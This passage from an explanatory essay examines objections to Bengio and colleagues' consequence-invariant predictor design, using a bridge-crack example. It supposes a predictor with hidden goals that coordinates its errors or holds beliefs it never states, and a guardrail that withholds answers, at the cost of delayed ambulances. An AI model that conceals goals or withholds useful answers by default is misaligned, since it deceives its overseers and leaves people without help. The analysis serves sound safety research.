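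Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, since training then does not directly select for dangerous predictors. This argument is not a proof, because the theorem requires only that some finite C exists. Nobody can calculate C or R directly in practice, and searching for dangerous predictors could show that an estimate of R is too low but not that it is high enough. Bengio and colleagues also say that invariance is hard to test from a predictor's behaviour, and they leave open exactly how the formal definition relates to the informal requirement.

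Another objection is that training for accuracy might produce a system that has its own goals and predicts well because that serves them. An invariant training process does not rule this out. Bengio and colleagues answer that such a system would have to coordinate its errors, which they expect to be rare, or reveal its goals in the statements it uses to explain its predictions. They concede that a system could hold beliefs it never states.

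A predictor can also influence later datasets. Each training run uses fixed data, but the next run may include records of what happened after people used the previous predictor. If engineers repeat its mistake about long cracks in their reports, the new data will include those reports. The design would record them as claims that engineers made, not as facts, which should limit the damage. But this does not protect against changes in what gets measured. If engineers stop measuring cracks that they believe are harmless, they never collect the data that could correct the mistake.

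The design also has major drawbacks. The predictor would not start from an existing language model, and nobody has built one to this design. The guardrail also treats withholding an answer as the cautious choice, though Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't always. For example, if the engineer closes the bridge whenever she gets no assessment, the ambulances have to take a longer route.
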